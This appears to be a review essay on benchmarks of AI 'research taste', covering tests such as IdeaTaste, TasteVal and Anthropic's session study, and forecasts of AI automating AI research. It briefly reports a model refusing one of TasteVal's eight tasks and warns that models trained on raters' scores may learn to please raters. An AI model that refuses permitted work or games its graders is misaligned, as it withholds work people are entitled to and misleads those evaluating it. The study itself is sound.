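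On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time. Early models tended to suggest crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't. From January 2026, almost all new frontier models won more often than they lost, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create a fair comparison. A Chinese news report on the test, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), gives a win rate of 93% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

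The models did much worse on questions. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model won half of its comparisons. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was significantly better than Snyder. With 15 proposals per model, a win rate near 50% could be off by up to 25 percentage points, and with 19 models, a single significant win could be luck.

Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful concept, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. But if the grades were random, the models would have won about half of the time, and most won less than that. The graders must have shared some preference, perhaps one that only the language-model graders applied consistently.

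One scholar's record supports only the narrow conclusion that recent models write designs in Snyder's style of research that look more convincing than his published ones. Some of his papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of evidence have risen since. He also had to find data and finish each study, whereas nobody has tried to carry out the models' designs. The follow-up by Si and colleagues shows that a plan can look more convincing before it is tested than after.

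The comparison of research questions, by contrast, is unfair to the models, because Snyder's highly cited papers are the successes of a long career and helped define what his field considers important. A model could do worse than those papers and still choose better questions than most political scientists do. Testing that would require proposals from ordinary researchers, or new ones from Snyder. Hall and Myers say they would love to test the models against ideas he hasn't published yet.

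### Training on ratings and training on results

Ratings matter more once developers train models on them, because a model trained to please raters may learn to write appealing proposals instead of choosing productive ideas. In the follow-up study, the AI ideas first received higher ratings than the other group on all four scores, but choosing them on that basis would have brought no benefit.

Bao and colleagues trained a model on their scientists' ratings. In biology, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher in 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. They note that these figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers were different people judging full papers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well scientists would have done on the same pairs. Scientists also rated hypotheses close to their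 own as more probable and more feasible, so an idea generator trained to raise those two scores could succeed by proposing ideas similar to the ones scientists already have.

Developers can reward results instead. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs it and reports how well the ideas worked. They used it on training a small model to solve maths problems and on training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In each round of the search, a model wrote 50 or 80 ideas, some of them variations on earlier successes and others new.

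| Task | Starting point | Best idea found | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for maths came from a student in a graduate class, and the human result for training time came from a public contest. The 69.4% is also the best score among about 500 ideas, measured on the same problems the search used to choose the best idea, so it would probably be slightly lower on new problems.

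These gains came more from testing than from good judgment beforehand. On the maths task, each model's new algorithms scored between 44.5% and 46.5% on average, which is worse than making no change. The search succeeded by testing hundreds of ideas and keeping the few that helped. Laboratories can do this only when each experiment takes few resources. The 43 projects in the human study took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time.

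Si and colleagues also used the results to train the idea generator with reinforcement learning. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas didn't get better. On the maths task, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed runs counted as zero. On the other task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 at the end.

This is probably because this kind of training rewards the average score, while a laboratory needs only one idea to succeed. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%, and each bold idea is equally likely to score 60% or 0%. The bold ideas average only 30%, so training would favour the safe one. But if a laboratory tried ten bold ideas with independent chances of success, at least one would almost certainly score 60%. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that were too similar to one another, but stopped after seeing no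 clear gain in the first rounds.

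## Comparing models' research choices with what researchers did next

Testing research ideas by carrying them out is slow. But thousands of researchers already choose projects and publish the results, so an examiner can use their choices as the outcome label with almost no extra work. The examiner picks a cutoff date, asks a model to propose research from the papers available by then, and checks how closely the proposals resemble later papers. In a simpler version, the model chooses between two next steps for a project, one of which the project's researchers recommended.

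These designs test problem choice more directly than asking a model to forecast which method will perform best, because the model has to decide what to work on. But they measure agreement with other researchers, who may have chosen badly.

### Deciding what counts as a match

No proposal is identical to a later paper, so the examiner needs a rule for how similar the two must be to count as a match. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used an automatic rule. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them after reading papers from before June 2023 and half from the topic's name alone. Jiang compared the meaning of each idea with that of 27,589 later papers and counted a match if the similarity was at least 0.96 out of 1. He scored each idea by the citations and conference acceptance of its most successful match. The ideas based on earlier papers matched at least one later paper 81% of the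 time, compared with 42% for the others, and had an average score 2.5 times as high.

The size of this advantage depends on the threshold. At 0.93, almost every idea matched a paper and the ratio was only 1.1, while at 0.965 it was 3.8. The model's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Jiang calls those six months a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before the cutoff for there to be one. One idea that Jiang presents as a success matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023, before the training data ended. But both sets of ideas came from the same model, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

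Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, used a language model to judge whether forecast ideas matched later papers. In their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, a model reads recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and forecasts five ideas. The judge compares each idea with the ten most similar papers from the following four months. It gives 0 to 3 points each for how well the problem matches, how well the method matches and how fully the paper carries out the specific idea. A match needs at least 5 points for problem and method together and at least 2 for how fully the paper carries out the idea.

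Working from a summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 proposed at least one idea that matched a later paper in 76% of 624 trials. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, did so in 95%. These rates overstate the models' foresight because each trial allowed five attempts at matching any of an average of 313 later papers. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's individual ideas and 55% of Qwen's matched a later paper.

Qwen's ideas were also vaguer. Li and colleagues had a language model rate a sample of forecasts for breadth without seeing any later papers. The broadest forecasts matched 41% of the time and the most specific ones 21%. When a match required all 3 points for the specifics, the share of trials in which another model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a match fell from 53% to 5%. When a different judge scored the same forecasts, the share fell only from 50% to 19%. Human judges may not be more reliable, since eight annotators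 who labelled pairs from an earlier version of the test agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.135).

A graded score doesn't need a threshold. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models the papers that had most influenced a later paper and asked for the later paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 rated each answer's similarity to the real one from 1 to 10. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, and an unrelated paper from the same broad category scored 1.27. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could also search the earlier literature, scored 5.86. Submitting one of the influential papers unchanged would have scored 4.31, so most of the agent's score required no new idea.

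The influential papers also reveal part of the answer. In one example, they covered questions that can't be answered from a text and how language models internally represent true and false statements. The real paper looked for an internal signal that a question is unanswerable. The agent proposed almost the same thing and scored 9, but much of the idea is seeing that those two lines of work belong together, and the examiner had supplied that part.

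### Broad directions and concrete approaches

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran the largest test of this kind. They froze the literature at the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents built on six language models searched these papers and wrote over 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared them with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026:

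1. A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.
2. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals, one heading at a time.
3. Agreement counted for more on headings where papers rarely agree. If a share p of the 2026 papers agreed with another 2026 paper on a heading, its weight was −log₂ p. A heading that half the papers share has a weight of 1, and one that a sixteenth share has a weight of 4.
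4. The score was the weighted share of the papers' headings that at least one proposal matched.

The 2026 papers scored between 10.5% and 13.9% when compared with one another, which Zhong and colleagues call the human level. The models averaged 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on a separate score for their choice of earlier papers to cite. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only slightly. Exposure to the 2026 papers during training didn't seem to help either, since the two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than the four newer ones.

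Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community is working on but rarely its concrete approaches. One of their examples involves mixture-of-experts models. These use only some of their parts, called experts, for each word, and fetching the experts from memory slows them down. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained such a model to reuse recently fetched experts. One AI proposal contained the same idea. Another was to predict which experts to fetch, without changing the model.

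The evidence that models find the right directions is limited to one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one area, automated research. When its agents were assigned topics and could read each other's proposals, they covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. When they chose their own topics, their proposals covered 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers. Much of the agreement therefore came from the topics the examiners assigned.

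Agreement was also low on specific problems. The table shows Zhong and colleagues' results averaged over the four areas and, for the two models, also over four agent setups.

| 2026 papers matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

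Llama reached 26% of the human level on problems and 31% on approaches, so its gap was no wider on approaches. DeepSeek reached 8% on problems and 5% on approaches. The models agreed with researchers on broad topics, but they were already far below the human level on specific problems.

Some of the gap on approaches may come from researchers' experimental results rather than their judgment. Researchers usually try an approach before publishing it and drop it if it fails, whereas the agents read abstracts and ran no experiments. For example, a team that tried predicting which experts to fetch and found it too slow would have published something else.

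### Whether matched proposals are better

A proposal without a match could be a good idea that researchers overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. The widest gap was in expected success, where the papers scored 70.7 and the proposals 50.4. That comparison favours the papers because their abstracts usually report that the method worked. The reviewers also recognised the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, which may have lowered their ratings.

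Unmatched proposals scored lower than matched ones on expected success (46.6 compared with 54.2), and Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched ones are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost equal (37.9 and 39.2). Comparing the models gives even less reason to treat matching as a sign of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas but got the lowest overall rating (22.5), while DeepSeek matched few and got the highest (46.9). Llama's proposals may have matched more often because they were vaguer, as Qwen's were in IdeaForecastBench, but Zhong and colleagues didn't measure this.

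### Choosing the authors' next step

Giving a model two options removes the need to decide what counts as a match. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026 whose authors had recommended next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, results and recommendations, and reworded the recommendations in a common style. Trehan and Chopra paired these with recommendations from similar papers, keeping only alternatives that Claude judged plausible and clearly different. Eight models then chose between the two options in each of the 80 pairs, which were shown in both orders. The table shows four of the models.

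| Model | Authors' option both times | Alternative both times | Answer changed with order | Authors' option, one random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Each of the eight models agreed with the authors in both orders on between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs. In a pilot, ten people judged 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' option in 61.1% of 95 answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with the models' scores in the first column. The last column gives comparable scores for the models, since a model that changes its answer when the order is reversed picks the authors' option in exactly one of the two orders.

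By that measure, the people scored within the models' range of 55% to 76%. But they judged a small subset of the pairs and could skip questions, and six of the ten had no degree above a bachelor's. So the pilot can't show whether models agree with authors more often than experienced researchers do.

A rule that always picks the option whose text is more similar to the project description would beat every model. It would select the authors' option in 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), regardless of the order of the options. This is unsurprising, because authors describe next steps in terms of their own project and the alternative comes from a different project. A model could therefore get a high score by recognizing which option belongs to the paper, without judging which is the better research, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse at choosing directions.

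The models don't seem to follow the similarity rule. When they chose the alternative in both orders, the authors' option was more similar to the project 77% of the time, close to the 80% expected if similarity had no effect on the models' choices. A better test would use pairs in which both options are equally similar to the project. It could also compare steps that authors recommended and later took with steps they recommended and dropped.

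Trehan and Chopra report "author alignment" instead of accuracy, because a model that disagrees with the authors might have chosen the better direction. In one case, a system of cooperating AI agents sent tasks to the right agent 90% of the time, and its authors wanted better software for coordinating the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to work on long tasks first, for the sensible reason that ten steps in a row at 90% would succeed only about 35% of the time.

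Most of the disagreements look less considered. Trehan and Chopra took the cases in which seven of the models had chosen the alternative in both orders, and asked the same models to predict what the authors would choose, a question that does have a right answer. The models still chose the alternative in both orders 73% of the time, and switched fully to the authors' option only 7% of the time. So in most cases they had misjudged what the authors wanted, rather than recognised it and decided against it.

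### Agreement with the community as a standard

Zhong and colleagues also say that the matching score measures agreement with a community's choices, and that a low score doesn't by itself mean lower quality. Yet they conclude from their results as a whole that the models' low scores reflect a deficit in research taste. This conclusion depends on the community choosing well.

There is some reason to think that what researchers did next reflects good judgment, since they spend months on the work they choose and know a good deal about what is practical. In Jiang's test, among the ideas based on earlier papers, those that a language model rated more feasible tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.25.

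What researchers do next also depends on funding, fashion and the tools they have. If a company releases a cheap new model in February, papers that use it may appear by August, and an agent that has read only the previous year's papers can't anticipate them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers writing the 2026 papers could read work from 2026. That shared information probably makes those papers more similar to one another and so raises the human level.

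Matching also rewards continuing existing work. In automated research, the 2026 papers overlapped more with earlier literature than DeepSeek's proposals (10.3% compared with 4.2% to 6.3%), partly because research groups extend their own projects. Jiang calls this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a drawback of measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends.

The bias makes one of Jiang's main findings harder to interpret. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), which Jiang takes as evidence that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. But genuinely new ideas will also resemble fewer of the papers published soon afterwards, so a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same correlation.

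The best research direction may be one that nobody took. If a model had proposed in 1970 to build on Erdős and Rényi's random networks, its proposal would have matched little research for decades. When a proposal does match, researchers did the work without the model's help, so a laboratory that followed the proposal would have gained at most a head start.

Nobody has carried out the unmatched proposals, so any one of them might be worthless or might be the most valuable of all. This is the selective labels problem again. An examiner could test this by having researchers carry out random samples of matched and unmatched proposals. Si and colleagues' researchers needed 103 hours per project, so carrying out 20 of each would take about 4,100 hours, and samples of that size could detect only a large difference.

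## Choosing experiments in AI capabilities research

In AI capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, it takes much less work to test research choices by running the chosen experiments. A researcher can often train a small model on one chip within hours, and a program can score the result. An examiner can therefore let people and AI models choose experiments, run them all and measure how much progress each person or model makes.

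Forecasters of AI progress want measurements of research judgment because some of them expect it to determine how much AI systems can speed up AI research.

### Why forecasters treat judgment as a multiplier

If AI agents take over a laboratory's coding, the laboratory will soon have more experiments ready than its chips can run. It can then speed up only by getting more chips or by learning more from each experiment. *TastyBench* therefore describes research taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier". A laboratory that learns as much from one experiment as its rival learns from two has effectively doubled its computing power.

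The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI systems will automate AI research, puts this idea into equations:

1. Coding labour and computing together determine how fast a laboratory runs experiments. Neither can fully replace the other. Even with unlimited coding labour, research would speed up only by some finite factor, which the modellers put between 2 and 201.
2. Research effort is the speed of experimenting multiplied by the laboratory's average research taste.
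3. Software efficiency S, the capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of training computing, grows at the rate dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly.
4. Better software produces more capable models, which have better taste, and this raises research effort again.

In this model, doubling taste doubles research effort, but doubling the computing for experiments increases it by at most 57%, because the modellers give computing an exponent of 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns.

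The loop in step 4 can accelerate by itself. Suppose each doubling of S multiplies taste by 2^m and makes further progress 2^β times harder. The next doubling then takes 2^(β−m) times as long. If m is larger than β by 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and an endless series of them would take less than eight times as long as the first. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity, and in their model it continues until software approaches physical limits. It occurs in 38% of simulations with the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from past experiments without running new ones.

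Some forecasts don't depend on this loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It extends existing trends in computing and automation, and predicts extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if AI systems never develop superhuman research taste. Research judgment would then affect how soon such systems arrive more than whether they do.

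### How much researchers are assumed to differ

The AI Futures Model gives the median researcher a research taste of 1 and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. It assumes a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. It also places AI models on this scale, with their taste rising as they become more capable. An AI model three times as many standard deviations above the median as that top researcher would have a taste of about 50. No human has been that far above the median, so human data can't show whether the scale still holds there.

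The evidence about people is also thin. The modellers cite a survey with 12 respondents and advise readers not to rely on it much. In the answers, taste rose about as much per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, which fits the assumed shape of the distribution. But the survey collected opinions about how much researchers differ, not their results on the same problem. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

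A 3.7-fold difference would be hard to produce just by picking well from a list. Suppose the values of the projects on the list have a spread of s = 2, and a median researcher identifies the better project in 60% of pairs and funds the tenth that look best. By the gain formula, a perfect judge choosing from the same list would gain only about three times as much. To reach 3.7 times, the best researchers would also have to choose from longer lists, think of better experiments or learn more from the results. The AI Futures Project counts all of these as taste.

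### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, measures this kind of multiplier directly for experiment choice. The test separates choosing experiments from programming them:

1. A model or human expert, called the Researcher, receives a task in AI development, with training data and a validation set for checking progress.
2. The Researcher describes an experiment in words but may not write any code.
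3. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and reports the results without interpreting them. If the description leaves out something important, the agent sends it back.
4. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment. The run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours on the clock, whichever comes first.
5. The Researcher picks one result as the official submission, and its score on a hidden test set is the final score.

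Because all Researchers use the same coding agent, differences in their scores should come mainly from how they choose and interpret experiments. Two other models check that Researchers don't dictate code and that the agent's reports don't contain research advice.

The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. They published a similar task that isn't part of the test. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web text in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and its average prediction error across the nine languages is the score. The Researcher might begin by giving every language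 an equal share, which would require repeating the small supply of Zulu text more than four times. The next experiment could test whether removing spam helps more than changing the shares.

Tests with a maximum score soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best possible scores on TasteVal are far above experts' scores, so better models can still score higher.

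For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first paid each one to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

### The compute multiplier

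The compute multiplier is the number of chip hours the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needs. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If the expert uses 40 chip hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model uses 40 and the expert passes the model's final score after 10, it is 10/40 = 0.25. Each model made six attempts at each task, and its overall multiplier is the geometric mean over attempts, then over tasks.

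Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would reach the expert's score with about 17 hours of computing (95% interval about 9 to 35) instead of 40. This saving is in time on one chip. It doesn't imply that a laboratory could do the same work in the same time with fewer chips, because running experiments one after another allows more chances to learn from the results.

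The 17 hours are an average over tasks on which a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. They are also partly an indirect estimate, because a direct comparison can't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the results into expert units, at a rate that varies up to ninefold between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone changes the model's multiplier only to 2.25.

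The baseline is demanding in one respect, because it compares a model's average attempt with the best of about three experts. If experts differ as much as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three typically has about 1.4 times the taste of the median expert. Opus 5.5 would then be about 3.3 times as efficient as a median expert, close to the 3.7 that the forecast assigns to a one-in-a-thousand researcher. However, this estimate applies only to choosing small experiments for a fixed task.

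Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, at about $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 40 chip hours account for only $100 of each figure, and exclude the computing used for the models' thinking. At this scale, Opus 5.5 reaches the expert's score with about $57 less chip time, which is less than a third of the language model cost of a run. The saving would matter much more for an experiment that uses thousands of chips.

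More thinking also produces better choices. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. In another version, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at the highest setting, though the difference could be due to chance.

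### Two trends from the same runs

TasteVal also has a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how quickly they were reached. A simple baseline solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. The table shows both measures for some of the 20 models. Its last column converts each compute multiplier into hours.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Hours to reach the same score: expert / model |
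|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.2 / 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 4.8 / 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 11 / 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 34 / 40 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 40 / 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 40 / 25 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 40 / 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 40 / 17 |

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Their performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in pace.

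Both trends can hold because progress slows during a run. Suppose that, late in a run, each doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to the score. An expert who finishes with 1.0 after 40 hours had 0.9 after 20. A model that is always 0.12 ahead of the expert finishes with 1.12, which is 12% higher. But it passes 1.0 after about 17 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2.3. If its lead doubles to 0.24, its final score rises by 11%, to 1.24, while its compute multiplier more than doubles, to 5.3.

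TasteVal's results follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each 10% rise in the final score went with a rise of about 16% in the compute multiplier. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the figure was about 33%, and between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 it was about 120%. These numbers are rough because the estimates for individual models are uncertain. But the trends also change as expected when Jaffe and Sherburn count only the early hours of each run, while scores are still rising quickly. The compute multiplier then grows more slowly and the performance multiplier grows faster.

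Much of the acceleration may therefore come from the shape of the curve rather than from faster improvement in the models. The models' error in forecasting experimental results has also fallen steadily. Still, the final scores may have accelerated somewhat, because the test for a change in the performance trend is weak and its best candidate turning point is also December 2025 (p = 0.12).

The compute multiplier is the more useful measure for a laboratory short of computing, because it measures actual hours of computing saved. But how fast it grows depends on how quickly the returns to extra computing diminish in the particular task. If extra computing keeps producing large gains in frontier research, the same improvement in models would save a smaller share of the computing.

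### Whether this is only metric optimisation

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, a score to improve and a validation set that closely matches the final test. The models may therefore only be good at improving a score that somebody else chose, which is a narrower skill than research taste.

The models don't seem to succeed by cheating. Final scores come from data the Researcher never sees, and an audit found no rule-breaking in the official submissions of the four leading models. The objection is instead that the models try combinations of known methods until the score goes up.

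Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 official submissions with the literature and classify each as following an existing recipe, combining published components, substantially changing a component or including an invention. Runs with higher compute multipliers contained more combinations and more changed components. None of the submissions included an invention, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

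However, the experts' submissions weren't inventive either: 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component. With only forty hours on one chip, competent recombination may work better than originality. The results therefore don't show that people are more inventive than models, and the test can't show how either would do on a problem that requires a new idea.

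For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the validation set and the scoring rule and described the goal only loosely. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who had worked with the score visible. Both models made their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing what to measure is an important part of research, and it is even harder in fields such as AI safety, where Baig and colleagues had to use experts' preferences as the standard.

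The experts also handled noise better. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Ignoring noise may do little harm when the scoring is precise, as it is on TasteVal, but could do much more when each result is noisy and expensive.

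Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* responds to the objection by arguing that major new ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, improving a given metric is a large part of capabilities research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made some small-scale training code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times faster.

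But this reply holds only if somebody has already chosen a metric worth improving. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, the agents' high score didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. TasteVal tests experiment choice on small problems with quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that it leaves out the choice of problems and that frontier research seldom has such a clean measure of progress.

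### What the results do to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model, using parameters from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators. Kokotajlo and two colleagues had supported the design of TasteVal. His parameters imply that taste doubles with about every 8 points models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Since December 2025, TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points. Using this faster rate instead raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

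Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The calculations assume that the recent trend continues, that it applies to frontier research and that problem choice improves as fast as experiment choice. The results also depend heavily on the period chosen. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, which would have made a singularity less likely than under Kokotajlo's own parameters.

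They also tried an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress can sustain itself if it responds strongly enough to the quality of researchers. If AI systems direct all research, TasteVal's trend is fast enough to sustain progress across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, the trend is fast enough only in the upper half of that range, and it is too slow across the whole range once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. The result depends on how much research judgment AI systems take over and how quickly they improve at the part TasteVal measures.

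### Next steps in real research sessions

Everyday research seldom has a clear score. When a training run keeps crashing or a model does unexpectedly badly on a test, the researcher has to decide what to investigate next. Anthropic studied such decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems.

Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each one what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 59%, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026.

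With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. If Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of 13 points would appear only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had been poor, so Mythos Preview's score of 64% doesn't show that it chooses better than researchers do. Anthropic also says that the comparison isn't like for like.

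As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. These two figures show how common detours would have to be for a model to match researchers overall. If a share p of all moments are detours and the rest are strong choices, the model wins half of the comparisons when:

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.50

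Mythos Preview would match researchers only if they were going off course about 68% of the time (p = 0.30/0.44). If they were off course 10% of the time, it would win about 24% of comparisons.

The true threshold could be somewhat different, because the 20% is for the models in general and Mythos Preview may have done better. If it won 30% of the comparisons at strong moments, the threshold would be 59%. Anthropic's figures also don't cover the many decisions that are neither detours nor clearly strong choices.

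Winning half of the comparisons wouldn't make a model as useful as a researcher, because each detour counts equally even though one may waste ten minutes and another a week. A model that wins fewer than half could still be valuable as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to listen to it. Nobody knows at the time which moments will turn out to be detours, so the model's confidence would have to be a good guide to when it is right.

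### A judge that knows how the session ended

Hindsight helps the judge in some ways. For example, because the cause of the crash is already known, the judge can recognise a suggestion that would have led there sooner. But the judge has the result of the researcher's step and only a description of the model's step, which nobody carried out. When the researcher took a detour, the judge is comparing a step that is known to have failed with one that might have worked. This may favour the model, because Si and colleagues found that untested research ideas often look better than they turn out to be.

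At strong moments, the bias probably favors the researcher instead, because the researcher's step is known to have worked and a different suggestion may look worse even if it would have worked equally well. The 64% may therefore be too high and the 20% too low. If the true figures were 58% and 35%, the threshold for parity would barely change, to 65%. But with one detour in ten moments, the model would win about 37% of comparisons instead of 24%.

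A Claude judge might also favor suggestions from other Claude models because their reasoning or writing resembles its own. The result for strong moments shows that the judge often picks the researcher's choice, but a smaller bias is still possible. If this bias added five points to the models' score in both sets, the corrected figures would be 59% and 15%, and parity would require about 80% of moments to be detours. Human judges who didn't know the source of each suggestion could help detect the bias, though they would have the same problem with hindsight.

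The percentages don't account for advantages that the researchers and the models each had. The researchers had Claude's help during the sessions, so their choices weren't purely human. They may also have known things about the project that never appeared in the session, such as what a colleague had already tried. The models could build on everything the researcher had found up to that point.

Laboratories can also measure how much research gets done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its researchers' experiments, how they use agents and spend their time, and how many lines of code they change. Such figures can show that a laboratory is running more experiments, but not whether it is choosing better ones.

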